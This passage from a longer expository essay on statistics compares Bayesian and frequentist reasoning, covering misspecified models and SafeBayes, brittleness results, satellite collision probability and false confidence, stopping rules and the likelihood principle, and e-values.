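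They tested it on a target population with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, using 200 observations from a biased source with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and 50 from the target. Over 100 runs, the 90% interval from the ordinary posterior on the biased data never contained the true mean. With exact weights, the interval contained it 89% of the time. When a classifier had to estimate the weights from the two samples, coverage fell to 62%, and the typical error in the mean was 1.11. Using only the 50 target observations gave a typical error of 0.13 and coverage of 91%. The method therefore looks useful where somebody knows the weights, as the ministry does, but this experiment gives little reason to use it with estimated weights.

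### A billion to one for the wrong coin

A posterior can also mislead when there are few unknowns, if the model leaves out the truth. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, begin their explanation with a coin. Suppose the coin is fair, but the model allows only an 80% or a 20% chance of heads and gives the two equal prior probability. Each head multiplies the odds in favor of 80% by four, and each tail divides them by four. If 100 tosses give 55 heads, the odds are 4¹⁰, or about a million to one. With 58 heads they are 4¹⁶, or about four billion to one. A fair coin gives at least 55 heads or at least 55 tails in over a third of all runs of 100 tosses, and each of those runs produces odds of at least a million to one for one of the two wrong values.

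The obvious fix is to allow every probability of heads, but a fix like this isn't always practical. Grünwald and van Ommen show that problems can arise in the standard linear model, which is probably the most common model in applied statistics. In their main experiment, the outcome depends on four predictors, each with a true coefficient of 0.1, plus random noise. The analyst doesn't know this and averages over models with 0 to 50 predictors, using conventional priors.

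In the version where the model is correct, the noise has variance 1/40 everywhere. In the other version, a fair coin toss decides whether each data point is "easy", with all the predictors and the outcome exactly 0, or comes from the same formula with noise variance 1/20. The average noise variance is therefore the same in both versions, and the true line is still in the model. The model is wrong only in assuming that the noise variance is the same for every point.

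With the correct model, the Bayesian predictions were excellent. With the easy points, their squared error was about three times the best achievable until around 100 observations, even though those points lie exactly on the true line. The posterior favored models with far too many predictors and was overconfident about its accuracy. It eventually recovered, but more slowly when the analyst allowed 100 predictors instead of 50. Grünwald and van Ommen infer that with an unlimited number it might never recover, though they haven't proved this for the linear model.

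A single linear model has one noise level, so it can't describe data that are exact where all the predictors are 0 and noisy elsewhere, but an average over many models can. If the posterior combines a low noise level with many uncertain coefficients, its predictions are precise at that point, because the coefficients don't matter there, and vague everywhere else. This average fits the data better than any single linear model does. The Bayesian predictions are very good when judged by the logarithm of the probability given to each outcome, as the regret bound for logarithmic loss requires, but poor when judged by squared error, which is what most users of regression care about.

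### Turning down the learning rate

As a remedy, Grünwald and van Ommen raise the whole likelihood to a power η, which they call the learning rate. It has the same role as η in the betting algorithm. Setting η = 1 gives the ordinary posterior, and η = 0 gives back the prior. In the coin example, η = 0.1 would turn odds of a million to one into odds of four to one. In the single-reading example, η = ½ would move the estimate from X/2 to X/3 and raise the posterior variance from 1/2 to 2/3.

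The analyst then has to choose η. The usual Bayesian approach would be to pick the value that makes the observed data most probable, but this failed in the experiments, since the bad posterior was good by exactly that measure. Their method, SafeBayes, goes through the data in order:

1. For each candidate η, compute the posterior from the observations so far.
2. Draw a parameter value from that posterior, and calculate the loss from predicting the next observation with that value alone. Average this loss over all possible draws.
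3. Add up the losses over the whole data set, and use the η with the smallest total.

Because SafeBayes computes the loss for one parameter value at a time, a posterior no longer gains from mixing many bad models into a good average. In the first illustration, SafeBayes chose an η of about 0.4. In the main experiment, it predicted well with the easy points included but needed about twice as many observations as with the correct model, which is reasonable because half the points carried almost no information. When the model was correct, SafeBayes was usually only slightly worse than ordinary Bayes.

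Grünwald and van Ommen call their data "evilly chosen" and say that whether real data cause the same trouble needs further study. Some changes to the setup helped ordinary Bayes. One published prior worked well until they increased the share of easy points. Three common frequentist ways to choose the number of predictors, AIC, BIC and cross-validation, also had severe problems on the same data. Choosing η by cross-validation with squared error did work.

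Bruinsma and colleagues object that a learning rate obscures what the likelihood means and invalidates the usual justifications for Bayes' theorem. They are right, since a bookmaker can use his trick against someone who updates with η = 0.4, as he can against anyone who doesn't update by Bayes' theorem. But those justifications assume that the analyst's prior covers everything she thinks possible, and an analyst who uses a linear model for convenience has already dropped that assumption.

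### A gap one millionth wide

Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2015) prove in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* that, by some measures, an arbitrarily small error in a model is enough to make Bayesian estimates unreliable. They measure the distance between two models by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the models give to the same event. Suppose an analyst chooses a model, a prior and a quantity to estimate. However small a distance she allows, if the data are precise enough, the models and priors within that distance give posterior estimates that together cover every value the quantity could take under her original model and prior. This holds for any number of observations.

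In their example, an analyst has a single observation, 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, and wants to estimate the mean of the distribution it came from. In model A, the distribution moves from the low end of the scale to the high end as a parameter θ goes from 0 to 1. With a uniform prior on θ, the posterior estimate of the mean is 0.5. Model B is identical, except that when θ is below 0.999, the density is a billion times lower in a narrow gap around 0.5. If the gap is a millionth wide, the probabilities the two models give to any event differ by at most one in a million. But in model B, the observation would be almost impossible unless θ is above 0.999, so the posterior estimate of the mean is close to 1. A similar model would give an estimate close to 0.

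In *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2018), an analyst fixes her prior beliefs about the mean, the variance and any finite number of similar features of an unknown distribution. Priors that agree with all those beliefs can still give any posterior estimate of the mean between 0 and 1. This brittleness requires data on a continuous scale or something close to it. Bayesian conclusions are stable when the number of possible outcomes is finite.

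The natural objection is that this is the wrong measure of closeness. Bayes' theorem uses the density at the observed point, where models A and B differ by a factor of a billion, so they aren't close in the respect that matters. Nobody would propose model B, and nobody could have known where to put the gap before seeing the data. If someone had chosen its position in advance, the chance of the observation falling into it would have been under one in a million.

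Owhadi and colleagues reply that checks of sensitivity to the prior always look for the worst case given the data, so anyone who rejects their priors for being chosen that way must reject such checks too. They add that the problem isn't confined to total variation. Kullback–Leibler divergence does depend on ratios of densities, but the sensitivity to tiny changes in the prior, measured this way, still grows without limit as data accumulate. They also tried limiting how much the probability of the data could vary between the distributions that the prior allows. In their example, the probability that a new observation lies in the top quarter of the scale could be at most 1/2 before the data. When the probability of the data could differ from a reference value by up to a factor of two, this limit rose to 0.8 after the data, and with a factor of ten it rose to 0.99. When the probability of the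 data couldn't vary at all, the limit stayed at 1/2, but nobody could learn anything from the data. They conclude that learning and robustness conflict.

They do accept that these worst-case limits aren't the only measure of robustness, and that one could ask how much posteriors differ over data sets that might occur. This seems the more useful question for an analyst who chose her model honestly. The theorems show that closeness in total variation doesn't guarantee a trustworthy posterior, but not that ordinary posteriors are usually wrong. Non-Bayesian methods can have the same problem. With the same single observation, a maximum likelihood estimate of θ would jump from 0.5 in model A to 0.999 in model B.

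### Confidence intervals under a wrong model

The easy points can also make confidence intervals too narrow. Suppose an analyst fits a line to data with one predictor, where half the points are exactly (0, 0) and the rest have noise. The usual standard error formula for the slope averages the noise over all the points. But the easy points carry no information about the slope, so the formula understates the variance of the estimate by half. The nominal 95% interval contains the true slope only about 83% of the time, and more data won't fix this.

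Wrong models also mislead both schools about the tails of a distribution. Someone who fits a normal curve to data from another distribution will get the right mean and standard deviation, whether by Bayesian updating or by maximum likelihood. Under the normal curve, a value at least six standard deviations from the mean has a probability of about two in a billion. Owhadi and colleagues point out that under other distributions with the same mean and standard deviation, the probability can reach 1/36, about 14 million times as much. They call the comparison extreme, since a moderate amount of data would rule out such a distribution, but smaller errors in the tails can easily go unnoticed.

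Frequentists have several methods that need fewer assumptions. One is the "sandwich" standard error for the slope, which weights each point's squared error by how much that point affects the slope. The easy points then add nothing to the standard error, and in large samples the coverage returns to 95%. Thomas and colleagues use the same correction on their weighted posteriors, which were too narrow in their simulations. It brought coverage closer to the 90% target in most cases, but it couldn't fix intervals centered on the wrong value. Also, if the true relationship is curved, a sandwich interval covers the slope of the best-fitting straight line, which may not be what the analyst wants to know.

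An analyst can compute a confidence interval for the median of a distribution without modeling the distribution's shape. With ten independent measurements from a continuous distribution, she can report the interval from the second smallest to the second largest. This interval misses the median only if at most one measurement falls on one side of the median. The probability of that is the same as the probability of getting at most one head or at most one tail in ten tosses of a fair coin, which is 22/1,024. The coverage is therefore about 98% for any shape, though it can be much lower if the measurements depend on each other.

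The strongest guarantees come from randomness that the researchers control, as in the student survey. The ministry doesn't need to know anything about which students are firstborn, because the coverage depends only on π. But it does need to be sure that the interviewers followed the plan. In the Whitetop experiment, Neyman suspected that the aircraft crews had not followed theirs.

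## Satellite collisions and false confidence

In the problems above, a Bayesian went wrong because of a bad prior or a wrong model. In satellite collision avoidance, the two sides can agree on the model and the arithmetic and still give opposite advice. When tracking data suggest that a satellite may pass close to another object, its operator must decide whether to move it. Moving it uses fuel and interrupts its work, but a collision could destroy it and scatter debris that threatens other satellites.

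### How worse data lower the collision probability

The two objects usually pass each other so quickly that analysts treat their relative motion as a straight line and consider only the plane at right angles to it. The satellite is at the center of this plane, and the other object crosses the plane at an unknown point θ. They collide if θ is within R, their combined radius, of the center. The tracking data give an estimate of θ at distance D from the center, with normally distributed errors. Suppose the errors have the same standard deviation S in both directions.

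With a flat prior on θ, the posterior is a normal distribution centered on the estimate, and the collision probability is the part of it within R of the center. If S is much larger than R, this is roughly the density at the center times the area of the circle:

(R²/2S²) · exp(−D²/2S²)

For a combined radius of 10 meters and an estimated miss of 500 meters, the formula gives:

| Tracking error S | Collision probability |
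|---|---|
| 100 m | 1 in 50 million |
| 200 m | 1 in 18,000 |
| 354 m | 1 in 6,800 |
| 1 km | 1 in 23,000 |
| 5 km | 1 in 500,000 |

The probability is low with an error of 100 meters because the data nearly rule out a collision. It is also low with an error of 5 kilometers, but there the reason is that the object could be almost anywhere, and few of those places are within 10 meters of the satellite. Engineers call this second effect probability dilution. It begins when S exceeds D/√2, here 354 meters.

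Hejduk, Snow and Newman, in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for "Dilution Region" Events*, compare this to two cars in a large parking lot. If we know the cars are at opposite ends, we know they aren't side by side, but if we know only that both are somewhere in the lot, we can say they probably aren't side by side without having checked where they are. Elkantassi and Davison (2021), in *Space Oddity?*, see no paradox here, because the objects either will collide or won't, and the calculated probability is only an estimate that approaches 1 or 0 as the tracking improves.

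### Collisions that never set off an alarm

In *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017) examined what happens when operators rely on collision probabilities and tracking errors are large. Even when the estimated paths point to a direct hit, the computed probability of collision is only 1 − exp(−R²/2S²), where R is the combined radius of the two objects and S is the standard deviation of the tracking error. If S is ten times R, that is 0.5%, so the analyst will always be at least 99.5% confident that the satellite is safe, even if it is about to be hit. Ratios above ten are normal, because satellites are meters across and tracking errors are usually hundreds of meters.

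Operators therefore act on much smaller probabilities. Balch and colleagues examined a threshold of 4.4 in 10,000, which a NASA group used to identify high-risk approaches. If two objects are heading for a head-on collision, D comes entirely from tracking error, and exp(−D²/2S²) is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The collision probability exceeds a threshold t when this value exceeds 2tS²/R², so the chance of an alarm is about 1 − 2tS²/R².

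At a ratio S/R of 10, the alarm goes off for 91.2% of head-on collisions. At 20 it goes off for 64.8%, and above about 33.7 it never does. For two objects with a combined radius of 5 meters, the alarm can't go off unless the tracking error is below about 170 meters.

NASA's threshold is now 1 in 10,000, which catches more collisions. *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation*, by Morris, Hejduk and Newman, applied the same kind of formula to the tracking errors recorded one day before each close approach for three missions from 2021 to 2024. On average, the threshold would have caught 71% of direct hits for Terra, 70% for NOAA 20 and 39% for the Fermi space telescope.

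### The false confidence theorem

Balch and colleagues argue that the trouble isn't specific to satellites. They proved that for any true parameter value, and any two percentages below 100%, such as 99% and 95%, there is a false claim about the parameter that gets a posterior probability of at least 99% in at least 95% of data sets. The theorem covers any prior, as long as the posterior has a density with a finite peak. The proof is short:

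1. The height of the posterior's peak varies from one data set to another. Pick a number η that the peak stays below in at least 95% of data sets.
2. Draw a region around the true value, small enough that its size times η is 1%.
3. In those 95% of data sets, the region's posterior probability is at most its size times the height of the peak, so at most 1%.
4. The claim that the parameter lies outside the region is false, but it gets at least 99%.

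In the single-reading example with a flat prior, the posterior density never exceeds 0.4. So if θ is 3, the posterior assigns at least 96% probability to the false claim that θ is outside the interval from 2.95 to 3.05, whatever the reading is.

Hardly anyone would care about that claim. Carmichael and Williams (2018), in *An exposition of the false confidence theorem*, agree that the mere existence of such claims is not alarming, and looked for cases that matter. The worst cases they found involved nonlinear functions of several parameters. In one example, they estimated the ratio of two means, 0.1 and 0.01, from 100 observations of each with standard deviation 1. The true ratio was 10, but in more than 80% of data sets the posterior gave at most a 5% probability that it was between 6 and 14. The example is extreme because each mean is estimated with a standard error of 0.1, which makes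 the smaller one almost impossible to tell from zero.

The miss distance is also a nonlinear function of two parameters, the coordinates of θ. Like the sum of the squared readings in Stein's problem, D² is too large on average, here overestimating the true squared distance by 2S². The flat-prior posterior adds another 2S², since its average squared distance is D² + 2S². Balch and colleagues accept that analysts must check case by case whether a false claim that is assigned high probability matters in practice. It matters here because the claim is that the satellite is safe, which is what the operator wants to know.

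### Beliefs that don't add up to one

Balch and colleagues blame false confidence on the rule that probabilities add up to 1. When poor data give little support to a collision, the rest of the probability goes to a miss. *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (Martin, 2019) proposes degrees of belief that don't have to add up to 1, so an analyst with poor data can have little belief in either a collision or a miss. Martin and Chuanhai Liu require these beliefs to be valid, meaning that a false claim gets a belief of 1 − α or more in at most a share α of data sets. For example, it can get 95% belief or more in at most 5% of them.

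Ordinary confidence regions can supply beliefs that are rarely high for false claims. The analyst gives 95% belief to any claim that is true everywhere in her 95% region, and none to other claims. A false claim can get 95% belief only if the region does not contain the true value, which happens at most 5% of the time. If she uses regions of every confidence level, an estimated miss distance of 500 meters with a 1-kilometer error gives a belief of about 0.1 in a miss and 0 in a collision, leaving about 0.9 uncommitted.

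Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, agree that the flat-prior answer misleads in repeated use, but they still want to use a distribution. They derive their confidence distribution from how the estimated distance would vary over repeated data sets. The confidence in a collision is the chance of getting an estimate larger than the observed one if the true distance were exactly R, the collision threshold. In their example, R is 2, the true distance is 1.99, the error is 2.5 and the estimated distance is 5. Their method gives 22% confidence in a collision, while the flat-prior posterior gives just under 5%.

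Martin, Balch and Ferson (2021) point out in *Response to the comment Confidence in confidence distributions!* that the false confidence theorem applies to confidence distributions too. When the true distance is 2, the false claim that it is outside the range from 1.5 to 2.5 still tends to get high confidence. They grant that a navigator cares only whether the distance is below R, and that the method is reliable for that question.

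Balch and colleagues propose drawing an ellipsoid around each object's predicted position and acting whenever the two ellipsoids come within the combined radius of the objects. An ellipsoid extending four standard deviations contains the true position 99.9% of the time. If a collision is coming and both ellipsoids contain the true positions, the ellipsoids must come within that distance. The rule therefore misses at most 0.227% of collisions, provided that the tracking errors are normal and unbiased.

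The ellipse rule leads to many more maneuvers. Hejduk and colleagues applied a 95% version to past close approaches of twelve NASA spacecraft. Among the approaches affected by dilution, the usual threshold would have triggered action in 33 cases one day ahead, compared with 335 for the ellipse rule. Hejduk and Snow (2024), in *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric*, applied a three-standard-deviation version to data from 2018 to 2023. For satellites 600 to 800 kilometers up, the usual threshold produced about one alert per spacecraft per year, compared with 78 for the ellipse rule. At 350 to 500 kilometers, the figures were 8 and 247.

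### Two questions about the same alerts

Suppose a million objects pass a satellite, crossing the encounter plane at points spread evenly over a circle centered on the satellite with a radius of 10 kilometers. If the satellite and each object have a combined radius of 10 meters, we should expect one collision. We can compare three rules for when to move the satellite. The first is to move if the collision probability is above 1 in 10,000. The second uses the same threshold, but if a large tracking error has diluted the probability, the analyst first shrinks the assumed error until the probability peaks. The third is to move if a 95% confidence region around the object's estimated position reaches the satellite.

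| Tracking error | Rule | Maneuvers | Share of collisions avoided | Collisions per 100 million ignored approaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | Collision probability | 780 | 98% | 2 |
| 100 m | 95% region | 600 | 95% | 5 |
| 1 km | Collision probability | 0 | 0% | 100 |
| 1 km | Maximum probability | 3,700 | 17% | 84 |
| 1 km | 95% region | 60,000 | 95% | 5 |

With a 1-kilometer error, the collision probability never reaches 1 in 10,000, so an operator who acts only at that threshold misses every collision. Balch and colleagues judge the rule by the share of real collisions it misses, and by that measure it is useless. A Bayesian looks at the share of ignored approaches that end in collision. That share is one in a million, which is also the average of the probabilities the operator calculated, because posterior probabilities are calibrated when the parameter comes from the prior.

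The choice between the rules depends on how bad a collision is compared with a maneuver. With the poor data, the 95% region takes about 63,000 maneuvers to prevent one collision. An operator who maneuvers when the chance of a collision reaches 1 in 10,000 is treating a collision as about 10,000 times as bad as a maneuver, so by her own standard 63,000 is too many. With a 100-meter error, she can prevent a collision for about 800 maneuvers, so better tracking helps far more than a different rule. But "99.99% safe" doesn't mean that the tracking has shown the satellite to be safe. In the example, an estimate of a direct hit with a 1-kilometer error raises the chance of a collision from one in a million to one in 20,000, which is still more than 99.99% safe.

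The example assumes that a flat prior over the circle matches how often objects cross at each point, which may not be true of real approaches. Elkantassi and Davison object that a flat prior over an infinite plane amounts to believing that the other object will pass infinitely far away. Morris and colleagues add that people usually justify the flat prior by ignorance, but that having no reason to favor one miss over another doesn't make all misses equally frequent.

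A Bayesian can agree and ask for a better prior. *Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction* (2025) limits the flat prior to the region that operators screen for close approaches, and outlines how to estimate a prior from past approaches. Morris and colleagues tried estimating a prior this way with data from the Hubble telescope, but the fit was so poor that they suspected a mistake in their own work. Even a good fit would depend mostly on large misses, but the operator needs to know how common the smallest misses are.

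They also added up collision probabilities over four years and compared the totals with a NASA model of debris traffic. If the flat prior hid much of the danger, the totals should have been lower than the model's figures. They were about the same for NOAA 20 and much higher for another satellite, ICESat-2. This is weak evidence, since the model may be wrong, but it doesn't suggest the usual probabilities are too low on average.

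A better prior also wouldn't necessarily help an operator catch more collisions. The prior in the table is exactly right, and the operator with poor data still misses every collision. Martin thinks that genuine prior information should be used when it exists, and Balch and colleagues allow in a footnote that a posterior based on real frequencies might count as a frequency. Such a posterior would be accurate about the approaches the operator ignores, but it wouldn't limit the share of collisions she misses.

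### What operators use

Hejduk and Snow describe the collision probability as nearly universally adopted in 2024, including by NASA and the French and Japanese space agencies. NASA presumes a miss unless there is good evidence of a collision. One reason is that about 92% of the objects in low orbit that could disable a satellite are too small to track, and operators already accept the risk from those. Hejduk and Snow think it would be inconsistent to demand large maneuvers whenever the data on a tracked object are poor. The comparison does show that the extra risk is small, but operators can't avoid the untracked objects, so accepting that risk is a poor reason to accept an avoidable one from tracked objects. A better argument for NASA's presumption is the number of maneuvers it avoids.

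Elkantassi, Chavez-Demoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Inference on the Miss Distance Compared to Collision Probability*, still call the collision probability a standard basis for managing risk. Some teams use the maximum probability instead, with thresholds from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 million that developed with little formal thought. Satcat's help page *pc dilution* says that its commercial software marks diluted approaches and reports both probabilities.

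Morris and colleagues also consider a test that presumes a direct hit and lets the operator ignore the approach only if the estimate would be very unlikely if that were true. The operator chooses in advance what share of direct hits the test will miss. Missing 1 in 10,000 would require about eight times as many maneuvers as now, according to a preliminary NASA analysis. Even a test that missed one in ten would catch more direct hits than the present threshold does for the three missions. Morris and colleagues think a known detection rate could be worth the extra maneuvers, especially for large constellations whose satellites steer themselves.

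## Whether it matters when data collection stopped

Bayesians and frequentists also disagree about whether they need to know why data collection stopped. Suppose two experimenters have identical data, but one fixed the sample size in advance and the other stopped when the result looked good. A frequentist will usually draw different conclusions in the two cases, while a Bayesian whose prior doesn't depend on the stopping plan will draw the same conclusion in both.

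### Nine successes and three failures

Ann and Ben each test a treatment to learn whether its success rate θ is above 50%, and each sees 9 successes and 3 failures. Ann had planned to treat 12 patients. Ben had planned to continue until the third failure, which came with his 12th patient.

A one-sided p-value here is the probability of a result at least as favorable as the observed one if θ is 50%. For Ann this means at least 9 successes in 12 patients, which has probability 299/4,096, or 0.073, as the textbook section *The likelihood principle* calculates. For Ben it means at least 9 successes before the third failure, so at most 2 failures in his first 11 patients, which has probability 67/2,048, or 0.033. Ben's result is therefore significant at the 5% level, but Ann's isn't.

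The likelihoods differ only by a constant factor. Ann's is 220·θ⁹(1 − θ)³, because 3 failures can fall among 12 patients in 220 ways. Ben's is 55·θ⁹(1 − θ)³, because his last patient must be a failure and the other two failures can fall among the first 11 in 55 ways. The 220 and the 55 cancel in the posterior, as the selection probabilities did in the student survey. With a uniform prior, Ann and Ben both estimate θ at 71% and calculate a 4.6% probability that it is below 50%.

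The likelihood principle makes this a general rule: if two results from experiments on the same θ have proportional likelihoods, they should lead to the same conclusions about θ. P-values and coverage violate the principle because they depend on results that might have occurred but didn't.

Supporters of the principle find it odd that a conclusion should depend on what an experimenter privately intended. In *The Likelihood Principle*, Berger, Wolpert and colleagues (1988) imagine an experimenter who dies without recording the stopping rule, which a frequentist would then have to guess. *Error Probing Tools versus Logics of Evidence* (2018), a chapter of Mayo's book, recounts how Savage heard the idea from the statistician George Barnard in 1952 and thought it scandalous. By 1959 Savage could hardly believe that anyone resisted it, but by then Barnard no longer accepted it for the kind of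 test they were discussing.

Even a Bayesian will care about the plan for when to stop if it carries information about the quantity being estimated. Savage and two colleagues gave the example of a man who is measuring how often lions drink at a pool and stops because lions chase him away, which is itself evidence about how often lions come there.

### Birnbaum's argument

In 1962 the statistician Allan Birnbaum argued that frequentists should accept the likelihood principle because it follows from two ideas they already hold. The first, sufficiency, says that if a summary of the data keeps all the information about θ, results with the same summary should lead to the same conclusion. The second, conditionality, is the idea in the earlier example of the precise and crude instruments. It says that if a coin toss decides which of two experiments to run, the conclusion should be the same as if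 the chosen experiment had been run without a toss.

1. Suppose a researcher tosses a fair coin to choose between Ann's plan and Ben's, and then gets 9 successes and 3 failures.
2. Whatever θ is, the odds are 220 to 55 that she was using Ann's plan. Knowing which plan she used therefore adds no information about θ, and by sufficiency her conclusion should be the same under both.
3. By conditionality, her conclusion under Ann's plan should be Ann's, and her conclusion under Ben's plan should be Ben's.
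4. So Ann and Ben should draw the same conclusion.

Mayo (2014), in *On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle*, objects that steps 2 and 3 require different calculations. In step 2, a frequentist who ignores which plan the coin chose will average the two p-values and report 0.053. In step 3, she must instead report 0.073 or 0.033. She can't do both at once, so the argument doesn't show that 0.073 and 0.033 amount to the same evidence.

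In *Discussion of "On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle"* (2014), the statistician Philip Dawid replies that the theorem is logically sound. He argues that Birnbaum's conditionality principle requires only that the two conclusions match and doesn't specify which to discard. He thinks Mayo confused it with a principle of David Cox's, which tells the analyst to condition on the experiment actually performed. He agrees with her that the likelihood principle doesn't follow from sufficiency and Cox's principle. In her *Rejoinder* (2014), Mayo insists that she used Birnbaum's own definition, and reports that Martin and Liu thought she had resolved the controversy. Michael Evans, in another *Discussion* of her paper (2014), accepts her reasoning but doesn't think it completely disposes of the theorem.

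Dawid seems right about the logic. A researcher who reports 0.073 under one plan and 0.033 under the other treats two results differently even though a sufficient summary is the same for both, so she gives up sufficiency for the combined experiment. But she can do so consistently if she applies sufficiency only after conditioning on the plan. Dawid calls such restrictions ad hoc and suspects that the stopping rule would still be irrelevant under some of them.

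Birnbaum later rejected the likelihood principle except for comparing two hypotheses chosen in advance, because it allowed conclusions that were very likely to be seriously misleading. Bayesians don't need his argument, since for them the principle follows from Bayes' theorem. But some of them violate it too, by using Jeffreys's prior, which depends on the sampling plan. With that prior, Ann estimates θ at 73% and Ben at 76%.

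### Sampling until the result is significant

The dispute matters most when an experimenter keeps checking the data and stops at the first significant result. In 1969 Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated how often this produces a false alarm. Ludbrook (2003), in *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation*, reprints part of their table, and Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives similar figures for more cases. These are for normally distributed data with no real effect and evenly spaced tests:

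| Number of tests at the 5% level | Chance of at least one significant result |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |
| Unlimited | 100% |

The false positive rate rises more slowly, reaching 23% after 100 tests, when each result is just a preference for one treatment or the other. This is partly because individual tests on small counts have false positive rates below 5%.

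To see why the last figure is 100%, suppose an experimenter tests after 1, 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000 observations, and so on. At each test, 99% of the data are new, so the experimenter has a nearly independent 5% chance of a false alarm. With unlimited tests, one of them will eventually give a false alarm.

Frequentists deal with this by planning the tests in advance and making each one stricter, as is done in drug trials. With ten tests, testing each at the 1.07% level keeps the overall error rate at 5%, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*.

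A Bayesian with a flat prior has no such protection. If the observations have standard deviation 1, her 95% credible interval after n observations is their average ± 1.96/√n, the same as the confidence interval. An experimenter who samples until this interval excludes zero is therefore certain to succeed, even if θ is zero. Peter Armitage raised this problem with Savage at a 1959 meeting. Savage replied with a different case, in which the experimenter compares two specific values of θ chosen in advance. In that case, the chance that the data ever favor the false value by a factor of r is at most 1/r. Mayo calls this a sleight of hand, because Savage never returned to Armitage's example.

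### What a proper prior prevents

In 1996 Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld showed that, under certain conditions, a Bayesian can't design an experiment that is sure to convince her of a hypothesis she now doubts. The main condition is that her prior is a proper probability distribution.

The posterior probability of a hypothesis, averaged over all possible results of the experiment, equals its prior probability. Suppose a researcher gives a drug a 50% chance of having an effect, and plans to stop when that probability reaches 95%. If p is the probability that she ever reaches 95%, her average posterior is at least 0.95p. That average must equal her prior of 0.5, so p is at most 53%. When she stops, the chance that the drug has no effect is at most 5%, so fewer than 3% of all her trials end in a false claim. That is at most about 5% of the trials of drugs with no effect,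 however often she looks at the data. Kadane and his colleagues extended the result to an onlooker who accepts the same model but has a different prior. The averaging argument fails for a flat prior, because its total weight is infinite.

Mayo's own example shows the difference. Suppose an experimenter stops after 169 observations because the average has just reached 1.96 standard errors, or 0.151. The flat-prior interval just excludes zero. Now suppose a Bayesian gives a probability of one half to θ being exactly zero, and spreads the other half over a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. When the average is z standard errors from zero, the Bayes factor in favor of an effect is

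exp(z²n / (2(n + 1))) / √(n + 1)

With z = 1.96 and n = 169, this is 0.52, so she can conclude that the data favor zero by almost two to one without knowing why the experimenter stopped.

A proper prior without this lump at zero gives less protection. With the normal prior alone, the 95% interval will still eventually exclude zero if θ is exactly zero. The Bayesian can answer that her prior gives no probability to θ being exactly zero, and that if she stops once she is 97.5% sure of an effect's direction, she will be wrong at most 2.5% of the time, averaged over effects drawn from her prior. She will be wrong more often if most of the treatments she tests have almost no effect. So a Bayesian with a good prior can ignore the stopping rule and stay calibrated, but Armitage wanted protection at θ = 0 whatever the prior.

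### A gambler who starts with one dollar

For a fully specified null hypothesis, Bayes factors provide both kinds of protection. Suppose a skeptic claims that a coin is fair and accepts bets at even odds, so a correct bet doubles the stake. A gambler thinks the coin lands heads 75% of the time. She starts with $1, and before every toss she puts 75% of her money on heads and 25% on tails. Heads multiplies her money by 0.75/0.5 = 1.5, and tails multiplies it by 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. Each multiplier is the ratio of the probabilities that the two hypotheses give to that result, so her money in dollars always equals the Bayes factor for 75% against 50%. After 9 heads and 3 tails she has 1.5⁹ × 0.5³, or $4.81, under either Ann's plan or Ben's.

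Jean Ville proved in 1939 that if the skeptic is right, the chance that she ever has $20 is at most 1 in 20. The proof goes as follows:

1. If the coin is fair, each toss multiplies her money by 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability, so on average it doesn't change.
2. Suppose she stops betting if she reaches $20. Her average holdings at any later time are still $1, since no sequence of fair bets changes the average.
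3. Let p be the probability that she has reached $20 by that time. She never has less than nothing, so her average is at least 20p, and p is at most 1/20.
4. This holds for every time, however late, so it also limits the chance that she ever reaches $20.

The same proof works for any fully specified null hypothesis and any alternative, including one that averages over a prior on θ. The prior only determines how the gambler divides her stake among the values of θ. A bad prior makes her win less when the null is false, but it can't raise the error rate above 5%.

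But she has to choose her bets before seeing the results. Richard Royall, a statistician who defended likelihood ratios as measures of evidence, gave the example of drawing an ace of diamonds from a shuffled deck. The hypothesis that all 52 cards are aces of diamonds makes this draw 52 times as probable as an ordinary deck does. Every other card has a matching trick deck too, so anyone who picks the hypothesis after the draw always finds strong evidence of a trick. If the gambler has to bet before the draw, she can put 1/52 of a dollar on each of the 52 possible trick decks. One bet pays 52 times its stake and the rest lose, so she ends up with the dollar she started with.

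### E-values

E-values extend this idea to null hypotheses that allow more than one distribution. An e-value is a nonnegative number that the analyst calculates from the data, and its average is at most 1 under every distribution the null hypothesis allows. By step 3 above, it reaches 20 with probability at most 1/20 if the null hypothesis is true. The gambler's $4.81 is also an e-value for the hypothesis that the chance of heads is 50% or less, because a lower chance reduces her average winnings.

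A Bayes factor for such a hypothesis isn't always an e-value. Suppose the null hypothesis says that the chance of heads is either 40% or 50%, and a Bayesian gives these equal weight, for an average of 45%. If her alternative is 60%, heads multiplies her money by 0.60/0.45 and tails by 0.40/0.55. If the coin is fair, each dollar she bets becomes $1.03 on average after one toss, so the skeptic is offering her a favorable bet even though the null hypothesis is true.

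Grünwald, de Heide and Koolen (2019), in *Safe Testing*, showed how to correct this. For a given alternative, they find the prior over the null hypothesis that makes the Bayes factor an e-value. Under mild conditions, this e-value also has the largest expected logarithm when the alternative is true, so the gambler's money grows as fast as possible in the long run. They work out the method for the t-test and for comparing two proportions. Bon and Robert (2024), in *A discussion of the paper "Safe testing"*, point out that this reverses the usual way of choosing a prior, since the alternative determines the prior on the null hypothesis.

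Researchers can multiply e-values from successive studies, even if they ran the second study only because the first looked promising. If the first gives 4 and the second gives 5, the combined e-value is 20. P-values can't be multiplied this way. *Safe Testing* calls the practice of deciding whether to run another study based on earlier results "optional continuation", as when a laboratory gets funding for a follow-up after an encouraging result.

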